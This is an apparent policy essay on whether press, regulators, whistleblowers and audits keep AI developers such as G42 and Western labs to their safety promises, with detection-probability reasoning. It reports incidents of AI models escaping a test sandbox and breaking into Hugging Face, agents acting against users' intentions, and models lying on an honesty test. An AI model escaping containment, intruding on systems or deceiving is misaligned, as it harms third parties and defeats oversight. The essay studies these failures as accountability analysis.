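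These options would affect outside checks very differently. A holding company registered in Delaware would be easier to sue in the United States, but the engineers who test the models could remain in Abu Dhabi, where the cybercrime law would still apply to them. An American majority owner could replace the board and demand test results. If the company also moved its model development to California, its staff could talk to reporters with much less risk of prison. The ownership clause could therefore do more for accountability than the chip monitoring, though BIS doesn't seem to have written it for that reason.

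If G42 became an American company, it would also lose the ability to offer governments "sovereign AI", which lets them use its computers while keeping legal and political control over their data. American law enforcement can obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. Abu Dhabi might accept somewhat fewer chips to keep G42 from becoming American.

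### How independent is the overseer?

BIS is outside G42's control, since Sheikh Tahnoon cannot dismiss its officials or give them orders. But those officials answer to President Trump, whose family has done business with the sheikh.

Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Senate Banking Democrats allege that the UAE benefited from at least ten American policy decisions after investing in the company. They rely heavily on newspaper reports and have an obvious political interest in the conclusion. The evidence is much stronger for some of their main claims than for others.

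| Claim | Status | Evidence and response |
|---|---|---|
| A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty four days before Trump took office | Established in outline | The Wall Street Journal reported the $500 million deal; World Liberty defended it and denied that Trump or Witkoff took part |
| MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance | Established | World Liberty announced it publicly in May 2025 |
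| The UAE received chips in return | Alleged | The approvals followed the deals; Helberg rejected the suggestion, and no authority has found wrongdoing |
| G42 worked with Huawei | Established | G42 later removed Huawei's equipment |
| G42 supplied technology that helped China improve its missiles | Alleged | Newspapers attribute the claim to American intelligence; the evidence is not public |
| G42 concealed Chinese holdings by moving them to another Abu Dhabi investor | Transfer reported, motive alleged | Helberg said the ties to China had ended, to the best of his knowledge |

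In 2023, G42 denied similar allegations about China. The World Liberty deal created further personal links between G42 and its overseer's family. According to Senate Banking Committee Democrats, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment.

None of this proves that the investment bought the chips. Helberg argued that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE didn't need to pay for access. The timing also doesn't fit a simple exchange well. G42 had received some chips under President Biden, missed out on the October 2025 approvals, and got only a nine-month permission in July 2026. If the sheikh had bought reliable favours, he might have expected better terms. But the conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acted on it, and it makes a lenient decision harder to trust.

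In the July rule, BIS also promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a republished CNBC report. BIS had justified the wider change partly by citing the UAE's help in the American war against Iran. A strategic partnership is a legitimate reason to sell chips, but it also gives the regulator a reason to overlook the partner's lapses.

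*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States received for its concessions. *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, by two of the same authors (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy), argues that the administration gave away all its leverage. That goes too far, because the April 2027 deadline still gives officials a reason to ask G42 for more. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes commentary on the rule that he considers inaccurate and says the rule will strengthen security.

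The UAE has leverage too. EnterpriseAM points out that the country invests in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that G42's shareholders Microsoft and Silver Lake have influence in Washington. A US administration that cut G42 off could upset a military ally, an important investor in American AI and some powerful American companies. It might do so if it caught G42 sending chips to China, but it seems much less likely to do so over a skipped safety test.

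The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the final say. Its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. A future safety condition for G42 would probably depend on the same arguments inside the White House.

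Congress has at least made some of this public. Helberg described G42's monitoring system because legislators could question him at a public hearing, and Democrats used the same hearing to ask about World Liberty. But so far, the questions in Washington have been overwhelmingly about China and the president's finances.

### The UAE's nuclear programme

Abu Dhabi has accepted much more demanding foreign inspection in nuclear power. The UAE published its nuclear policy in 2008 and signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 2009. All four South Korean reactors at Barakah were in commercial operation by 2024.

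American law requires such an agreement before the United States can export reactors or nuclear fuel, and gives Congress time to review it. The UAE accepted a legal ban on enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. If it did either, the United States could end cooperation and demand its exports back. The UAE also had to bring into force a protocol that gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to information and sites.

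International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons, much as the US Bureau of Industry and Security checks whether anyone has diverted chips. But Abu Dhabi also invited outsiders to examine nuclear safety. IAEA teams reviewed the UAE's nuclear regulator and later the Barakah plant's preparations for operation. The regulator's first head was William Travers, who had been the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An International Advisory Board under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, met twice a year and published its reports.

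The first reactor started in 2020, about three years late, partly because the operator's staff needed more preparation. The regulator issued the operating licence only in February of that year. It is hard to know how much the foreign reviewers contributed to the delay, and the state had its own strong reasons to avoid an accident. But an Emirati state company did wait for safety approval on a project worth more than $20 billion, in a country where local reporters and campaigners could do little to make it wait.

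Outside inspection of the UAE's nuclear program worked partly because the IAEA already existed. It had trained inspectors, written standards and decades of experience in other countries, including the United States, so the UAE could join an established system without appearing to submit to a rival. AI has no comparable international body, and developers and governments still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. The US government also asks American AI companies for little more than voluntary promises, so it has no strict domestic standard to apply abroad.

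The physical nature of nuclear power helped too. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, seal equipment and check the records against what is there, and a reactor takes years to build. Chips can also be counted, which is one reason export officials concentrate on them. But a model's weights are computer files, which are easier to hide than a reactor and can be copied in hours, and further training can change what the model does after the inspectors have left.

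Abu Dhabi also had a strong interest in earning the trust of Washington and foreign suppliers. It wanted foreign reactors in a region where governments suspected one another of seeking nuclear weapons, and neither Washington nor the suppliers would have gone ahead without assurances. In 2019 Qatar complained to the IAEA that the Barakah nuclear plant threatened the region's security and environment, which gave the UAE reason to want credible outside reviews even after construction. G42's buyers and suppliers want similar proof that its chips are secure. Few of them seem to require proof that it has tested its models for biological risks, although a large customer or BIS could start requiring it.

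The advisory board is the part of the nuclear programme that Abu Dhabi could copy most easily. It was formally a fairly weak check, because it couldn't punish anyone and the government chose its members. But Blix and his colleagues had reputations to protect abroad, and they could publish their views. A similar board for G42 and TII would need access to their test records and the right to report a missing test. It wouldn't require a treaty, a new American law or a way of counting model weights.

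## Have outside checks held Western developers to their promises?

The Gulf's lack of outside checks matters only if such checks work in the countries that have them. In the United States and Britain, outsiders have usually exposed a broken safety promise within days or weeks when they could see the breach. Governments have been slow to punish the companies, and no outsider is known to have stopped a developer from loosening a promise.

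| Dispute | Who raised it | How soon | Official penalty by mid-November 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reporters | About two weeks after launch | None known | Published test results a month after launch |
| xAI's missed framework deadline | The Midas Project | Within four days | None known | Published a framework three months late |
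| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | Within days of release | None known | Denied the breach |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Within days | None yet; a lawsuit and investigations are under way | Paused some training and tightened monitoring |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause | Anthropic announced it | Same day | None; no known law forbade the change | Kept the change |

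### Missing documents

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, according to TIME, and concluded that the model's hacking skills had improved significantly but were not yet dangerous. Press attention may have sped up the release of these results, but Google could have been finishing the document anyway.

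Google mentioned outside testers in the new pages but did not name them. In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that signatories had promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, took part in testing. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, sets out its case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary. Google had not answered an earlier media question on the subject, but it now told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers. The legislators got Google to disclose a fact it could have published at launch, but Google faced no known penalty.

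xAI was slower to respond. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft framework, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* recounts, and it promised a final version by 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that the date had passed with no new document, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The publicity had no obvious effect at first. In July xAI also released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The fuller framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, three months after the company's own deadline and six months after the one it had accepted in Seoul. xAI did at least publish one eventually, which TII and Mistral were not known to have done by early 2026.

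In the August framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which by her account lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

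Outsiders could catch the mismatch because both the limit and the score were public. G42 has published thresholds but no scores, so nobody could make the same comparison for its models.

A legal deadline seems to have worked better on xAI than a voluntary one. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and declared that the new version complied with the law. This time the company met the deadline, though it may have planned an update anyway.

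### A dispute with nobody to settle it

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the claim was right, OpenAI had probably broken both its own policy and SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

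OpenAI denied breaking its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently on long tasks. OpenAI was therefore relying on the absence of an ability that, by its own account, it had no robust way to test for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the original wording was clear.

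This dispute is close to the best that public questioning can achieve. OpenAI had acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, a watchdog found the passage, and the company had to defend its interpretation. But no independent body could decide who was right before the release. California's attorney general could have sought a fine of at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. His office is not known to have responded publicly to the claim. It may have investigated privately or accepted OpenAI's interpretation, but outsiders can't tell which.

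### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is the most serious recent test of outside checks on a Western developer, and someone else found the break-in before OpenAI did.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause on 20 July. On 21 July it announced that it was responsible.

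OpenAI's internal checks had failed for much longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

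The discovery depended little on freedoms that exist in California but not in Abu Dhabi. If a Falcon model had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face would presumably have noticed just as fast, and no Emirati law could have stopped the company from disclosing it. But when a developer skips a biological test, there is no victim to notice and report it.

#### Was OpenAI's disclosure voluntary?

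In OpenAI's defense, it disclosed the incident voluntarily. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. They report those incidents to the state, not to the public.

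But OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its involvement secret. By the time it spoke, Hugging Face had published news of the break-in, begun reconstructing the attack and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would probably have traced the models to OpenAI, which would have looked far worse had it stayed silent. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, when the subject was already in the news, while Google waited until the Wall Street Journal asked. The companies might have disclosed the facts anyway, but the July disclosures are weak evidence that they would be open when outsiders are unlikely to find out.

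Better evidence comes from May 2026, before the scandal, when METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. But participation was voluntary, so a company with worse incidents could have declined.

#### What METR could examine

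OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, to examine how its models had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions. No outsider is known to have had comparable access to G42.

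OpenAI still set the scope of the review, restricting METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and the days when OpenAI failed to recognise its own models' work. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of those failures. Six days was also short by METR's standard. In July, METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to run the models and analyse the training data.

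#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI did change its conduct. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

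Outside pressure was only one possible cause of the new safeguards. OpenAI attributed them partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The escaped models had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, and any competent company would want to prevent another break-in, even in a country without a free press. But publicity gave outsiders specific promises to check later, which a quiet internal repair would not have done.

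OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a stricter law could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI may have acted for both safety and competitive reasons.

Punishment has taken longer. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). By November, Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring the year before, had served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

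California sued two weeks later, four months after the break-in. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, as well as better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

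### Promises that companies loosened

Outside checks look weakest when a developer openly changes its promise instead of breaking it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version itself.

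Anthropic's reasoning was partly about competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the pledge had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced a ruinous slowdown, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

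Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. A promise that is too hard to keep could corrupt the tests that are supposed to trigger it, and outsiders would then learn less from the results. But dropping the pledge also removed the clearest standard by which outsiders could have judged Anthropic, which was whether it paused when its policy required it to. They now have to argue about whether its more flexible response was good enough.

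Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. It also records four further revisions between April and July 2026, so anyone judging Anthropic by its policy first needs to know which version was in force.

SB 53 did not protect the old pledge, because Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher reports that this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pledge without breaking the law. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find that it had complied. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on such promises, but the weakness she describes does not depend on Anthropic's motives, since any company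 has a reason to write less if the law enforces whatever it writes.

According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Reporters and campaigners watch these four companies more closely than almost any others, so a lack of attention can't explain the change. Competition probably explains more of it. G42 is not known to have loosened its framework, but it has also had less reason to, since its models are probably too weak for the promises to restrict it much.

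### Evidence for the White House promises

Famous disputes are a poor sample of how companies behave, because they include only breaches that somebody noticed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) more systematically examined the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. The White House first secured these commitments in 2023.

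Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They used only evidence published by the companies by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on about 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average, with a median of 50%. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

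A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept that part of its commitment. It does not prove a broken promise, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some high scores are also generous. Companies did very well on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that produce either. The White House had set up no system for monitoring the promises, so the study mostly measures what companies chose to reveal.

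Nearly all 16 companies are American and face similar laws and the same press and courts. Their scores still differ by as much as 70 points, so operating in a free country is not enough to make a company account for its promises. But outsiders watch some companies more closely than others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Greater scrutiny may have pushed the better-known companies to publish more, but they also have more staff to write reports and more advanced models to report on. The study cannot separate these explanations.

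## Does a safety framework mean less when nobody outside can expose a breach?

A published framework could mean less without outside checks because the developer has less to fear from breaking its promises, and because outsiders learn less when no breach is reported. Neither reason assumes that managers in Abu Dhabi are less honest than managers in San Francisco. The reasons depend on how likely someone is to expose a breach, which nobody seems to have measured for AI developers in any country. The closest evidence comes from research on economic statistics, local newspapers and corporate fraud.

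### The developer's incentive

Suppose a developer has promised to test a new model for biological risks, and the test would delay the launch. The developer would gain *g* by skipping it, mostly from launching on time. If outsiders found out, it would lose *L* through fines, cancelled contracts and a worse reputation. If the chance of exposure is *d*, the expected loss from skipping the test is *dL*. A developer that considered nothing else would keep its promise only when *dL* was greater than *g*.

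Suppose keeping the launch date is worth $5 million to the developer, and being exposed for skipping the test would cost it $20 million. With a 60% chance of exposure, skipping the test has an expected cost of $12 million, so the developer runs it. With a 5% chance, the expected cost is only $1 million, so the developer skips it. At 5%, exposure would have to cost more than $100 million for the developer to run the test.

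Few managers do this calculation explicitly, and many would run the test simply because they didn't want to help someone build a weapon. In the formula, conscience has the same effect as a smaller *g*. The incentive argument matters most when a manager is torn between testing and launching, because a modest risk of exposure could then persuade them to test.

### What silence tells outsiders

When outsiders rarely expose breaches, the lack of a reported breach is little evidence that a developer complied. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 20 skipped the test and 80 ran it. If outsiders expose 60% of breaches, they catch 12 of the 20. That leaves 88 developers with a clean public record, and 8 of them, or about 9%, skipped the test. If outsiders expose only 5% of breaches, they catch one. Of the 99 developers that still look clean, 19 skipped the test, or about 19%, which is almost the same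 as the 20% among all developers.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a breach before the outsider hears anything, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *d*) divided by [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. The table uses the same $5 million launch date and 20% starting chance.

| Chance that outsiders expose a breach | Loss needed to deter the developer | Chance of a breach after silence |
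|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than $100 million | 19% |
| 33% | More than $15 million | 14% |
| 60% | More than $8.3 million | 9% |
| 95% | More than $5.3 million | 1% |

The 20% starting point is arbitrary and can differ between developers. If the incentive argument is right, developers that nobody watches will break more promises, so their starting figure should be higher. But an outsider might have good reasons to trust a particular Gulf developer. Someone who began with a 9.5% chance of a breach would still put it at about 9% if weak detection turned up nothing, which is as confident as the outsider who began at 20% and had strong detection. A breach can still be unlikely when detection is weak, but confidence in the developer then has to come from something other than its clean record.

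The calculation also assumes that outsiders make no false accusations. If they detected 60% of breaches but also wrongly accused 10% of honest developers, silence would still lower the chance of a breach to 10%. Silence would provide no evidence only if honest and dishonest developers were equally likely to be accused.

In theory, a long silence is more reassuring than a short one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer skips the test at every release and an 80% chance that it never does, and that outsiders have a separate 5% chance of discovering each skipped test. After 18 releases with no reported breach, the chance that the developer skips the test would fall to about 9%. In practice, whatever hid the first lapse, such as a law against leaks, would probably hide the others too, so a long silence would be less reassuring than in this example.

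The least realistic assumption is that *d* is the same for every promise a developer makes. Outsiders could easily see that TII had not published a framework by the Seoul deadline, so *d* for that promise was close to 100% in Abu Dhabi. For a skipped internal test, *d* could be very low there, and perhaps not much higher in California if no employee spoke up. Vague wording lowers *d* everywhere, because reporters cannot expose a breach when it is unclear what would count as one. Stelling and colleagues found that loose commitments often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. Many of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

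### Growth figures in autocracies

Satellite records of lights at night provide a check on the economic growth that governments report, because places generally get brighter as their economies grow and governments can't easily fake the brightness. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared these records with countries' official output figures. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title.

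Autocracies reported more growth than democracies did for the same increase in night-time light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%.

Autocracies might differ from democracies in ways that affect night-time light but have nothing to do with honesty. Farming, for example, may produce less light than industry. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the skill of statistics offices, and the gap remained. In countries whose political systems changed, the gap appeared within about five years of a country becoming more authoritarian and disappeared in as few as three years when a country opened up. This timing is harder to explain by permanent differences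 between countries.

In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said autocratic governments avoided inflating figures that third parties could validate, such as international trade. They inflated figures for public investment and government spending instead, where the government is often the only source. An AI developer with the same habits would be truthful about a model whose weights anyone could download and less truthful about its internal tests. Outsiders who verified the claims they could check would be wrong to assume that the rest were accurate too.

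The 35% figure doesn't carry over to AI developers, because poor growth can threaten a government's survival, which gives rulers a much stronger motive to lie than a late model release would. The earlier version also found a larger gap in civilian dictatorships than in military or royal ones, so the average may overstate the problem in Gulf monarchies. In that version, Martinez applied a general correction based on each country's Freedom House rating, and the UAE dropped out of the 20 fastest-growing countries. Because the correction was general, the drop is not evidence that Emirati statisticians exaggerated anything.

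### Towns that lost their newspaper

Martinez compared whole political systems, which differ in many ways. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) isolated the effect of a single outside check by looking at American companies before and after a local newspaper closed. It compared sites that had lost their local newspaper with sites elsewhere, including others that belonged to the same companies. The data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 sites between 2000 and 2017.

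In the three years after a newspaper closed, violations at the affected sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. A declining town might lose both its newspaper and its well-run factories, so the three researchers looked for closures with an outside cause. They used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income from local newspapers. Closures that followed its arrival also led to more violations.

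Heese and colleagues could count only violations that regulators had caught. If a newspaper's closure also made violations harder to catch, the true increase was larger than they measured. The press may affect *L* as well as *d*. In an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, Heese said that a company can pay the regulator's penalty without harm to its reputation if local media make no fuss.

An increase of 1.1% in violations is small, and may reasonably suggest that the press matters less than reporters think. But an American town that loses its newspaper still has inspectors, courts and the national press. Most of these checks are weak at once where a Gulf developer operates, and the study can't show how much worse conduct becomes there.

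The study is also somewhat encouraging for people who rely on foreign reporters. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper, which suggests that a second newspaper can substitute for the first. Heese and colleagues also cite research on Russian companies, some of which improved their governance after negative coverage in the British and American press. Foreign coverage of G42 could have a similar effect if foreign reporters can find out what happened. But publicity doesn't always work, since other research they cite found that press coverage did not change how much companies paid their executives.

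### Who uncovers corporate fraud

A broken safety promise resembles fraud more than it resembles pollution, because in both cases the company has told outsiders something untrue and the proof is usually inside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it.

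No single group exposed most of the frauds. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, regulators outside finance 13%, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator responsible for exposing such frauds, exposed 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

Employees and reporters, who together exposed 30% of the frauds, are also the people Gulf law restricts most. Without them, detection might fall by less than 30%, because someone else might have found some of the same frauds later, or by more, because an employee's secret tip may have been behind some of the cases the researchers credited to others.

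American protections for whistleblowers look weaker in the details than in the totals. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers had any effect. Financial rewards seemed to work better. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the recovered money, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Laws that protect AI employees from retaliation but offer no reward may therefore raise *d* by less than their supporters hope.

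The share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after accounting standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. G42 has promised an annual outside audit, and an auditor with a duty to look for missing safety tests could expose some breaches that local reporters can't. But auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, and G42 would presumably choose its own auditor.

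These figures cover only the frauds that someone exposed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), the same researchers estimated how many stay hidden. They studied the other clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in 2001. These companies had to find new auditors, and reporters and investors searched them for the next scandal. Earlier research had suggested that they were no more dishonest than other companies. If three times as many old frauds then emerged at Andersen's former clients as at similar companies, normal scrutiny must have been missing at least two-thirds of such frauds.

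The best estimate of *d*, the share of corporate fraud that is detected, is 33%, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. The researchers regard it as an upper limit, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some fraud. The estimate varies with the type of misconduct, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement.

If detection at American AI developers is similar, the 60% in the worked example is too high. With a 33% detection rate, the absence of a reported breach lowers the chance that one occurred from 20% to 14%, which is only about five percentage points lower than with a 5% rate. The detection rate for skipped safety tests could be lower still, since investors can profit from finding false accounts but have no comparable way to profit from finding a missing test. On the other hand, few companies attract as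 much press attention as OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside checks on Western developers are probably useful, but the absence of a reported breach is much weaker evidence of good conduct than many people assume.

### Can a larger penalty make up for weak detection?

If the chance of exposure falls from 60% to 5%, the loss from being exposed has to be 12 times as large to deter the same breach. G42 might have more to lose than an ordinary company, because a scandal could embarrass its chair and the country's rulers, and because it depends on American chips. Losing access to those chips could easily cost G42 that much.

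But a penalty deters a breach only if that breach would trigger it, and no publicly known chip condition requires tests for dangerous abilities. If American officials added a testing condition and checked compliance, they would raise both *d* and *L*.

A large penalty can also make detection harder. A developer that would lose billions from exposure has a strong incentive to delete records and intimidate any engineer who knows about them. American companies have the same incentive, but a state-linked developer may also be able to call on prosecutors and the police.

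Abu Dhabi wants foreign governments and investors to trust its technology, which gives it a real reason to keep its promises but also a reason to appear to keep them. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which it is doing if they can't look at the tests.

### Rulers who enforce their own rules

A ruler may be better than a commercial board at keeping an expensive promise. If Sheikh Tahnoon ordered G42 to delay a model, he wouldn't have to worry about a staff revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. A state fund can also absorb the cost of a late launch more easily than a company that needs its next round of investment. That makes *g* smaller in the formula, so the developer may keep its promise even when *d* is very low. Abu Dhabi's patience with its nuclear reactors shows that this is possible in practice.

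The argument works only if the ruler wants the rule kept and knows when someone has broken it. A state that had staked its prestige on catching up with OpenAI might value an early launch more than investors would. A ruler also relies on subordinates for information, and they may tell him what he wants to hear. The Becker Friedman Institute describes an extreme case, in which the Soviet government so disliked the findings of its 1937 census that it executed the civil servants in charge. G42's engineers face nothing like that. But even a mild fear of bringing bad news would leave a well-meaning ruler as unable as outsiders to tell whether his staff had run the test, since he would hear nothing either way.

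So safety under one person's rule could be better or much worse than under a Western board, depending on the person, and outsiders would see the same framework either way.

### Reliable government as a substitute

Supporters of the Gulf model might reply that good government makes scrutiny less necessary. The National's editorial *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (November 2026) presents the emirate as a place where "advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another". The newspaper's owner is a brother of G42's chair, but many people with no such tie also consider Abu Dhabi well run. Its airports work, its public services are efficient, and it can carry out plans longer than one term of office.

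A competent government could run a good testing programme. However, people know that Gulf airports work because they use them, and a government that let them fail would hear about it quickly. Martinez's results suggest that this reliability may not extend to matters that only the government can see, since autocracies that inflated their spending figures still reported trade accurately. To show that Gulf developers are equally reliable about internal tests, outsiders would need to have checked a fair number of those tests.

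### What a framework does for the people inside

A framework can still be useful if no outsider reads it. It makes managers decide what they would do about a dangerous model before a launch date is at stake, and an engineer can cite it when a colleague wants to skip a step. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks, including Western ones, may be better at helping companies improve their own practices than at making them accountable to outsiders.

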